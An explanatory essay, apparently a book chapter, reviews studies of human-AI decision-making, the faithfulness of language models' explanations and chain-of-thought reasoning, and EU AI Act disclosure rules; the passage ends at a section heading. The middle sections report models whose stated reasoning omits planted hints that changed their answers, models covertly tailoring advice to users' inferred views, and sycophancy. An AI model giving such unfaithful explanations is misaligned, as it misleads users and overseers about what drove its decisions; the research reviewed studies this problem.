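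*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that scored people alone, the AI alone and people working with the AI, which gave 370 results to compare. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g:

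g = correction × (average with AI − average of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the groups, and the correction slightly shrinks results from small samples. Suppose people working alone get 70% of cases right, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A g of 0.64 would mean that people with AI average 76.4%.

| People with AI compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
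|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was people | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came from tasks with a fixed set of options (−0.27). For tasks such as writing text or making images, the average was positive (0.19), though not significantly above zero.

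Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows of the table with a study that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust themselves, but the pooled data don't test this.

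AI systems have become more accurate at many tasks since these experiments, so they probably outperform the people they assist more often now. If the pattern in the experiments still holds, people working with AI will do worse than the AI alone more often than they did then.

### What a null result leaves open

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI work together. They conclude that these features have no effect on that performance and suggest that researchers give them less attention.

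The result doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it comes mostly from comparing different experiments, with different tasks, participants and AI systems. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, the difficulty could have hidden a benefit. The results also varied enormously, and chance differences between samples can't explain about 98% of that variation. Suppose explanations raised g by 0.3 in half of all settings and lowered it by 0.3 in the other half. The average effect would be zero, but a designer who could tell the settings apart would still know when to use explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other features, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

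The average for confidence displays has a similar problem, because it combines confidence scores that distinguish right answers from wrong ones with scores that don't, and only the first kind can help users much.

The null result is better evidence against the broader claim that adding any kind of explanation usually improves decisions. Nearly half of the 370 results came from systems with explanations, so a large, general benefit would probably have shown up.

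### More agreement, right or wrong

A more direct test gives some people the AI's answer and others the same answer with reasons. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) did this with tasks such as judging whether a product review was positive. People and the AI were about equally accurate alone and more accurate together, but explanations didn't add to the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

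An explanation that leads people to accept the AI's advice more often can make their decisions more accurate if the AI is right often enough. Telling people to follow the AI more often could do the same, so a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the explanation helped anyone spot mistakes.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) re-analyses an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about how the AI reached its answer, so much of the gain probably had another cause, such as a greater willingness to follow the AI.

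This concern is greater with language models because they can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read the model's reasons in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

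Explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy, however they were worded. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. Explanations worded to be extremely persuasive slowed people down and did not increase agreement further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. In a follow-up analysis, much of the extra agreement seemed to come from cases where the AI was wrong. About 30% of participants who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who read persuasive explanations, but that difference could be due to chance.

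### Cheaper checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people solving mazes followed a simulated AI's wrong answers less often when explanations made the answers easier to check. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by it.

As with interrupting a user, checking an answer is worthwhile only if its average benefit outweighs the time it takes. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a participant would spend 30 seconds to avoid an error, checking is worth up to six seconds of her time. She won't spend a minute solving the maze herself, but she might spend five seconds following a route the AI has drawn.

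*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues more generally that explanations help people make better decisions when people can use them to verify the AI's answer. A route through a maze allows this, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A loan officer who is told that income contributed 40% of a credit score still has no way to check whether the applicant will repay. The risk graph in the Norwegian hospital let clinicians partly check the AI's answer, since they could replay the clip it pointed to but could not settle the diagnosis from it.

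This account also suggests that greater effort alone may not help, because extra time doesn't necessarily give people a new way to find out whether they or the AI is right. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures. An AI offered diagnoses without explanations and was right for 28 of the 40 images. One group expected a bonus of £1.50 and read that the disease was mild, while the other expected £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening. With the AI's help, the second group took longer over each image but was no more accurate and followed wrong advice more often. Johnson suggests that they found it hard to confirm their own judgements and deferred to the AI under pressure.

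Some results fit the verification account less well. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each decided on eight loan applications, with help ranging from none to a prediction with one of four kinds of explanation. Explanations based on the importance of each feature did not improve accuracy. Counterfactuals did, even though participants found them harder to understand and a counterfactual can't show whether an applicant will repay. Participants who saw counterfactuals also relied more on correct predictions, so the gain could partly reflect a greater readiness to agree with the AI.

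### What an explanation could be worth

Guo and colleagues reject the claim that explanations have to be verifiable. They start with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each outcome follows each pattern of evidence and always chooses the action with the highest expected value. If she can see the case and the AI's prediction, an explanation computed from them gives her no new information, so it can't raise her best possible score. Explanations can help real people only because people miss some of what they could learn from the case.

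Guo and colleagues therefore begin with the value of the case's data:

Potential value = best average score using the data − best average score without looking at the case

Suppose 40 of 100 patients have a disease, and each correct diagnosis earns one point. Someone who hasn't seen the patients' records does best by always saying "healthy", which scores 60. The records divide the patients into two groups of 50, one in which 35 have the disease and one in which 5 do. An ideal decision-maker says "disease" for the first group and "healthy" for the second, and scores 35 + 45 = 80.

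| Who decides | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker without the records | 60 |
| Doctor with the records | 66 |
| Doctor with the records and an explanation | 72 |
| Ideal decision-maker with the records | 80 |
| Ideal decision-maker with the records and the explanation | 80 |

The potential value is 20 points. The doctor already gets six of these by herself, which leaves 14 that better use of the records could add. This explanation gives her six of the 14. If the ideal score had been 67 instead of 80, no explanation of the records could have helped her by more than one point, and an experiment that found no effect would say little about the quality of the explanation. (A doctor who also sees how ill a patient looks may know something the records leave out, in which case the ceiling is higher.)

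Guo and colleagues applied this analysis to the product reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Compared with showing the AI's confidence, the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Nearly all the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgements had missed. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing result, but they did the calculation after the results were known.

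One objection to the verification thesis is that an explanation can improve decisions without revealing whether a particular answer is right. Suppose a system is right for 90% of adults and 50% of children, and a doctor is right for 70% of both. Among 50 adults and 50 children, she gets 70 right whether she always follows the system or always ignores it. She then learns from an explanation that the system applies adult norms to everyone. If she follows it for adults and decides for herself about children, she gets 45 + 35 = 80 right, even though she still can't verify any individual answer.

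This shows that verification isn't the only way an explanation can help. But Fok and Weld were mainly trying to explain experimental results, and an explanation that could help an ideal reader may not help a real one. Guo and colleagues did not compare verifiable explanations with unverifiable ones. A defender of the thesis could also say that the remark about adult norms works as a warning about reliability, much like a low confidence figure.

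### Help across many kinds of question

Most of these experiments used one or two narrow tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions on subjects ranging from long stories and graduate-level science to spotting deception. More than 420 lay people took part, and the AI was GPT-5-mini, a language model.

On the 952 questions used for the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the people was right 49.9% of the time. The researchers' best method for choosing between the two answers to each question, using the confidence of both, reached 69.3%. A perfect method would have reached only about 78%, because the people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of questions. The experiment was far too small to detect a gain of 0.4 percentage points.

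Xu and colleagues then looked at questions on which the AI was least confident. Participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, above the AI's 37.7% by less than one question. People improved by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right but by only 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. Because participants saw the answers and explanations together, the experiment can't show what the explanations contributed.

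Another version split each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer the ones the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on long stories, lowered it by nearly 42 on graduate-level science, and did not improve it on deception. For example, the AI split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so it never asked anyone whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

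### Learning from results

People may need practice before they can use an explanation. A doctor might discover over several months that a program tends to be wrong when it cites the edge of an image, but only if she finds out which diagnoses were wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. They found that the typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the papers included a condition with feedback.

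The table compares people working with AI and an explanation with the better of people alone and AI alone.

| | Results | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

These figures suggest that the overall null result for explanations may combine two opposite patterns. But the evidence that explanations help when people get feedback is weak, because it comes from 24 results and the interval includes zero. None of the experiments gave feedback to some people and not to others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues found an effect in the same direction after adjusting for the study features that Vaccaro and colleagues recorded, but they still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

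Marusich and colleagues gave participants feedback after every case, but explanations still didn't make them more accurate. Twenty cases may have been too few to learn from. GPT-4o's fluent reasons may also have contained nothing that distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, in which case more practice wouldn't have helped. Berger and colleagues examined three studies with records of every trial and found that people learned to follow a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

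### Clinicians and the AI's mistakes

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the exact conditions under which a person and an AI together outperform either alone. They describe each case with three digits, which show whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer were right (1) or wrong (0). For example, 101 means that a doctor was right and kept her answer when the AI was wrong, while 010 means that she was wrong and kept her answer even though the AI was right.

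If people never abandon an answer that they and the AI share, the conditions are:

The pair beats the AI when there are more 101 cases than 010 cases.

The pair beats the person when there are more 011 cases than 100 cases.

Under the first condition, a doctor who overrules the AI must be right more often than wrong. Under the second, when she switches to the AI's answer, the switch must help more often than it hurts. If people sometimes abandon an answer they share with the AI, cases where that answer was wrong and the final one is right (001) count in favour of the pair in each comparison, and cases where it was right and the final one is wrong (110) count against it.

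Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven sets of decisions by clinicians, who gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis.

| Task | AI | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% |
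| Endoscopy, inflammation | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, bowel lesions | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% |

Clinicians working with the AI did better than either alone only in the three tasks where the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, which matches the pooled results. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, was measured in only seven orthopaedists. All seven sets used recorded images, videos or traces, so they don't show what happened to patients. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of advice in general.

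The conditions in Campagner and colleagues' theorems follow from counting cases and would hold in any data, so the data don't validate the theorems, although Campagner and colleagues say they do. The counts are more useful for showing where a clinician and an AI go wrong together. In the four failures, the counts suggest that the clinicians did worse than the AI mainly because they ignored its good advice. When a clinician was right and the AI wrong, she kept her answer in 85% to 91% of cases, depending on the task. When she was wrong and the AI right, she switched in only 16% to 41%. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

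### How the measure changes the verdict

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people rely on AI when they should. Ten used what they call the traditional view, which looks only at the AI's answer and the final decision. Another ten also took the person's first answer into account, using two rates:

Relative AI reliance = 011 cases ÷ (010 + 011 cases)

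Relative self-reliance = 101 cases ÷ (100 + 101 cases)

The first is the share of cases in which someone who began with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one. The second is the share in which someone who began with a right answer kept it when the AI was wrong. The remaining two studies used a third view, with a separate name for each of the eight possible patterns.

The choice of approach can reverse the conclusion. The table shows the results of both common approaches for the 5,149 decisions in the bleeding task. It shows failures so that the rows are easier to compare, which makes the last two rates 100% minus relative self-reliance and 100% minus relative AI reliance.

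| Measure | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional over-reliance: final answer wrong when the AI was wrong | 438 of 852 | 51% |
| Traditional under-reliance: final answer wrong when the AI was right | 702 of 4,297 | 16% |
| Gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 75 of 485 | 15% |
| Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | 649 of 1,025 | 63% |

These clinicians followed the AI too readily according to the traditional measures, but not readily enough according to the other two. Most of the apparent over-reliance comes from 363 cases in which the clinician had already made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer, so the AI can't have caused the initial mistake.

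The explanation may still have done some harm when the clinician and the AI made the same error, by reassuring a clinician who might otherwise have looked again. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can't detect this harm because they leave out every case in which the clinician's first answer agrees with the AI's. They would also miss the benefit of an explanation that led a clinician to notice a shared error.

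Johnson's study shows a smaller discrepancy between the two measures. By the traditional measure, the group with higher stakes over-relied significantly more. Their relative self-reliance was also lower (33% compared with 42%), but that difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). A researcher's conclusion about whether stakes matter could therefore depend on which measure they reported.

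The finer measures require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, which may change how they use that advice. The veterinary radiologists who answered first hardly ever changed their minds afterwards. Results from these experiments may not apply to a clinic where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start. They also may not apply to experts in general, since 20 of the 22 studies in the review used novices.

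Improving one measure of reliance also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the experiment with meals, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance without significantly raising overall accuracy, although Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that improved appropriate reliance.

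## Can a language model be believed when it explains its own answer?

Suppose Clara's bank replaces its scoring program with a language model. The model refuses her loan, and when she asks why, it writes that her debt is too high for her income. That may be a good reason to refuse a loan, but it may not be why the model refused hers. If the bank changed only the postcode on her application and the model then approved it, the postcode affected the decision and the explanation left it out.

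With the old program, Clara could get a counterfactual explanation computed from the program itself, and anyone with access could repeat the calculation. A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what led to the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, warns that these explanations can be coherent but misleading, for example because models tend to tell users what they want to hear.

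An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the answer, which is different from being true of the world. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but its explanation cites high debt. High debt may well make borrowers more likely to default, but the explanation is unfaithful because debt played no part in the answer. An explanation that cited the postcode would be faithful, although a postcode may be a bad reason to refuse anyone a loan.

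Many models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this reasoning can affect the answer. But it can still omit something that influenced the answer or include something that didn't.

### Planting a hint

To test whether stated reasons are faithful, researchers plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it:

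1. They ask a question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer changed to the one in the hint.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Disclosure rate = cases where the answer followed the hint and the reasoning acknowledges it ÷ all cases where the answer followed the hint

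In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues, such as an expert's suggested answer, that changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, disclosed hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed such hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so a long explanation may still omit what changed the answer.

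Young then tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it changed their answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it. The rate also varied with the kind of hint.

| Source of the hinted answer | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
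| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| What an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as disclosure. For the table, Young had another language model judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Under a second method, which looked for key phrases first, the disclosure rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A model can write that a professor favours C, work through the problem and choose C without indicating how much the professor's view influenced its choice. Young's hints were also more explicit than those in the 2025 study, which may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of them.

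Some cases in which a model seems to hide a hint's influence may be false alarms. Young compared one answer without the hint to one with it. He used settings that reduce randomness, but adding any text to a question can change a borderline answer. Suppose a hint changes 20 answers and the model discloses it in 18. If three more answers switch to the hinted option for unrelated reasons, the measured disclosure rate falls from 90% to 78%. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that tests should allow for such variation instead of relying on a single run.

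A user who reads only the final answer may learn much less than someone who reads the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the models were told to select one answer, so some may have just given a short reply.

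### Asking about influences, and finding them in emails

A user could ask the model directly whether anything influenced its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tried this with 11 models. They mentioned planted hints in 20.7% of ordinary trials, though those trials include ones where the model ignored the hint and had little to disclose. When asked afterward whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that models see hints and choose not to report them.

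Another of Mehta's results casts doubt on that. When he told models to look for hints and report them, they reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. A "yes" to the follow-up question may therefore reflect how the question was asked. The rate of false reports may be lower than 68.2%, since his automatic check looked for words such as "hint" and could have counted a reply that there were no hints as a report of one. Either way, a user learns little from a model's agreement that something influenced it.

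Real influences are often less obvious than a planted answer. An assistant with access to a user's emails may learn her political views and adjust its advice to suit them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on this, including in a scenario about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. It checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter standard than mentioning the user's views.

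All 15 models recorded this decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as messages or browsing history, than when they read a summary of it. They also recorded it less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the material came through a tool than when it was in the user's own message. Each question had two sides, so some answers could have matched the preference by coincidence. The researchers excluded cases where the model took a firm side without the cue, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

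*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. No explanation lists everything, and a model might use the professor's opinion only to decide which option to examine first. If its reasoning left out only that, it would be incomplete but not false. In Young's test, however, every hint pointed to a wrong answer, so any argument for that answer had to contain a mistake. A reader who knew about the professor's opinion would have had a reason to look for the mistake.

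*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. One sign is that a model contradicts itself when a question is reversed. For example, it may answer "yes" when asked whether the first of two rivers is longer, and "yes" again when asked whether the second is. If it gives a different argument each time, at least one was probably written to fit the answer. The paper also reports that reasoning models do better than others but are still not entirely faithful.

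Another kind of test alters the written reasoning. If a researcher inserts a mistake into the steps and the answer stays the same, the answer probably didn't depend on those steps. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes earlier work in which models still reached correct answers after such changes. It also cites a remark that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. No leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), so users can't easily find published results for the assistant they use.

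### Asking what would change the answer

A hint test finds only influences that a researcher thought to plant. Researchers can instead ask the model what change to the input would alter its answer, make that change, and give the model the new input in a fresh conversation.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, what changes to an input would alter their predictions. The models predicted people's incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. The researchers ran each model on every possible combination of feature values, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each prediction. They then checked whether the change the model proposed, called a counterfactual, was valid, meaning that it did alter the prediction, and how much larger it was than necessary.

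Clara needs an explanation that is both valid and useful. Suppose the bank's language model follows the old rule, under which she needs €10,000 more income if her debt stays the same. Telling her that she would get the loan with an income of €200,000 and no debt would be valid but useless. Telling her that €5,000 more would be enough would sound helpful but be false, and she might reapply and be refused.

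The models made both kinds of mistake. When the researchers simply asked for counterfactuals, o3 always gave valid ones, but many were extreme. When asked how a house would have to differ to be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest values available for every feature in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest change only 15% of the time.

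Unstable predictions don't explain most of these failures. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* and found large differences between tasks. Results were worst in mathematics, where most models' counterfactuals worked less than 10% of the time. In one example, a model had to revise a word problem about a box of sweets so that its answer would become 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

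They also found that a model's answer to the revised input can depend on whether the earlier conversation is included. On an income task, one model's counterfactuals produced the intended answer 67% of the time in a fresh conversation and 99% of the time when the earlier exchange was included. A user who checks a counterfactual in the same chat may therefore get a reassuring result that wouldn't hold for a new application.

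A developer can avoid these errors by having software run the model on each proposed change and display only those that work. That would turn the self-explanation into a computed one, much like the counterfactuals for simpler models.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne also led a later study with a more favourable result. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer then predicts the model's answer for another patient who differs in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measure the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

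Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (100% − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it has produced 6 of the 20 points of improvement possible, or 30%. The 18 models tested, from families including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored between 11% and 37%. The observers were five other language models, so these figures don't measure how much people would have learned.

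A plausible explanation from any source might help an observer guess. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. This small advantage suggests that self-explanations contain some information that an outsider can't infer from the answer.

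Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least on dilemmas of this kind, with a gain of 6%, and most on predicting diabetes, with a gain of 43%.

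*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested people as well as models. The people saw a "robot's" answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question. Explanations made both people and language-model judges more accurate. For the judges, average accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Explanations written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning. The models that wrote the explanations, such as GPT-4, are now old.

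These results are compatible with the failed counterfactuals because the two tests require different levels of precision. Someone who reads that debt counted against Clara could reasonably predict that the model would approve a similar applicant with half the debt. That takes only a rough idea of which features matter and in which direction. The model would have to identify exactly where its answer changes to tell Clara how much more she must earn. The newer study also used newer models, so some of the difference may reflect progress, but even the best explanations in that study left more than 60% of the observers' mistakes uncorrected.

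### Reasons, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of how people use such explanations. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI that was right on half of them. Some of the AI's answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The last two columns below show how many questions people would get right with an AI of a given accuracy, calculated from the measured rates.

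| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | People right, AI 50% accurate | People right, AI 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. If these rates held at other levels of accuracy, sources alone would be best for an AI that is right less than about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation would be best above that. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which helps explain why, without an explanation or sources, participants agreed with wrong answers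 more often than with right ones.

The explanations in this experiment could not have been faithful, because they had no part in producing the answers. The researchers gave ChatGPT an answer, right or wrong, and asked it why that answer was correct. Participants still found the explanations persuasive. The sources came from a different system, Perplexity AI, and helped because most contained accurate information on the question.

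Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked on at least one source answered correctly 37% of the time and gave the AI's wrong answer the other 63%. People who had sources but didn't click answered correctly 24% of the time. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Participants accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance, so other features of those three questions could explain part of the gap.

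Later studies also found that people agree with an AI more when it gives reasons. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew a relevant fact that the AI lacked, and the researchers had told them so. Showing them brief reasoning still raised their agreement from 77.3% to 81.3%, and longer reasoning made no further difference. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed.

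In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants could not check the answers. Seeing reasoning, or an explanation written after the answer, made them accept more answers, both right and wrong. Only a dual explanation, which gave the case for and against the answer, made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports Miller's advice to show people the evidence for and against an option.

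### What an unfaithful explanation is good for

An argument can support an answer even if the model didn't use it to reach that answer, just as a correct proof is correct whatever led someone to write it. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, one question asked how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant first accepted the answer, then checked the sources and found the mistake. The explanation was useful because it contained an assumption the participant could look up, whether or not the model had relied on it.

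Checking an assistant's argument works less well when the argument is selective. An assistant could tell Anna that treatment lowers her risk of the complication from 20% to 12%, which is true, and leave out the treatment's 5% risk of harm. She could check the statement, find it correct and still make a choice she would regret. To decide, she needs to check the case for each option and its harms, including any the assistant left out.

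Users also can't tell from a sound argument when the system will fail. Suppose a user mentions that she wants to repay her mortgage early, and an assistant advises her to do so because the interest saved exceeds the penalty. She checks the figures, which are right. If her remark shaped the advice, the assistant might advise someone with the same finances who would rather keep his savings to keep them, and make equally accurate points about emergencies. Neither could discover this by checking the argument they received. They could ask again in a new conversation, state the opposite preference, and see whether the advice changes. They would also have to turn off any access the assistant has to their emails.

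The bank can use a good argument for refusing Clara wherever it came from, but she needs to know what the refusal depended on so that she can challenge or change it. If it depended on her postcode but the model's explanation cited her debt, she could spend a year paying off the debt and be refused again. The bank could check which factor mattered before she starts by running her application through the model with only the debt changed, and then with only the postcode changed.

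## What does the law require people to be told?

Clara can't run her own application through the bank's model with a different postcode, so she depends on what the bank has to disclose. The European Union and the United States both give people in her position some right to be told the reasons for a decision. They have separate rules on what developers should tell the professionals who use their systems.

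### Information for users in the EU

Many of the requirements in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's credit or select them for jobs. Under Article 13, as adopted in 2024, the provider of such a system must supply instructions that cover its purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A hospital might learn from the instructions that a program does worse with children than with adults. But Article 13 doesn't specifically require a confidence figure for each answer.

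The instructions go to the "deployer", the person or organisation using the system under its own authority. For Clara's loan, that is the bank, not the officer at the screen. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act). Someone who asks an assistant about her own mortgage is therefore not a deployer and is not entitled to the instructions, even though she makes the decision.

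Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. The article mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, which seems to have been the larger problem in four of Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical tasks. Being aware of this bias also doesn't help overseers tell which answers are wrong.

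Neither article applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit, employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text, explains that compliance had become harder than expected because technical standards and national supervision were late. The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

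### Explanations for affected people in the EU

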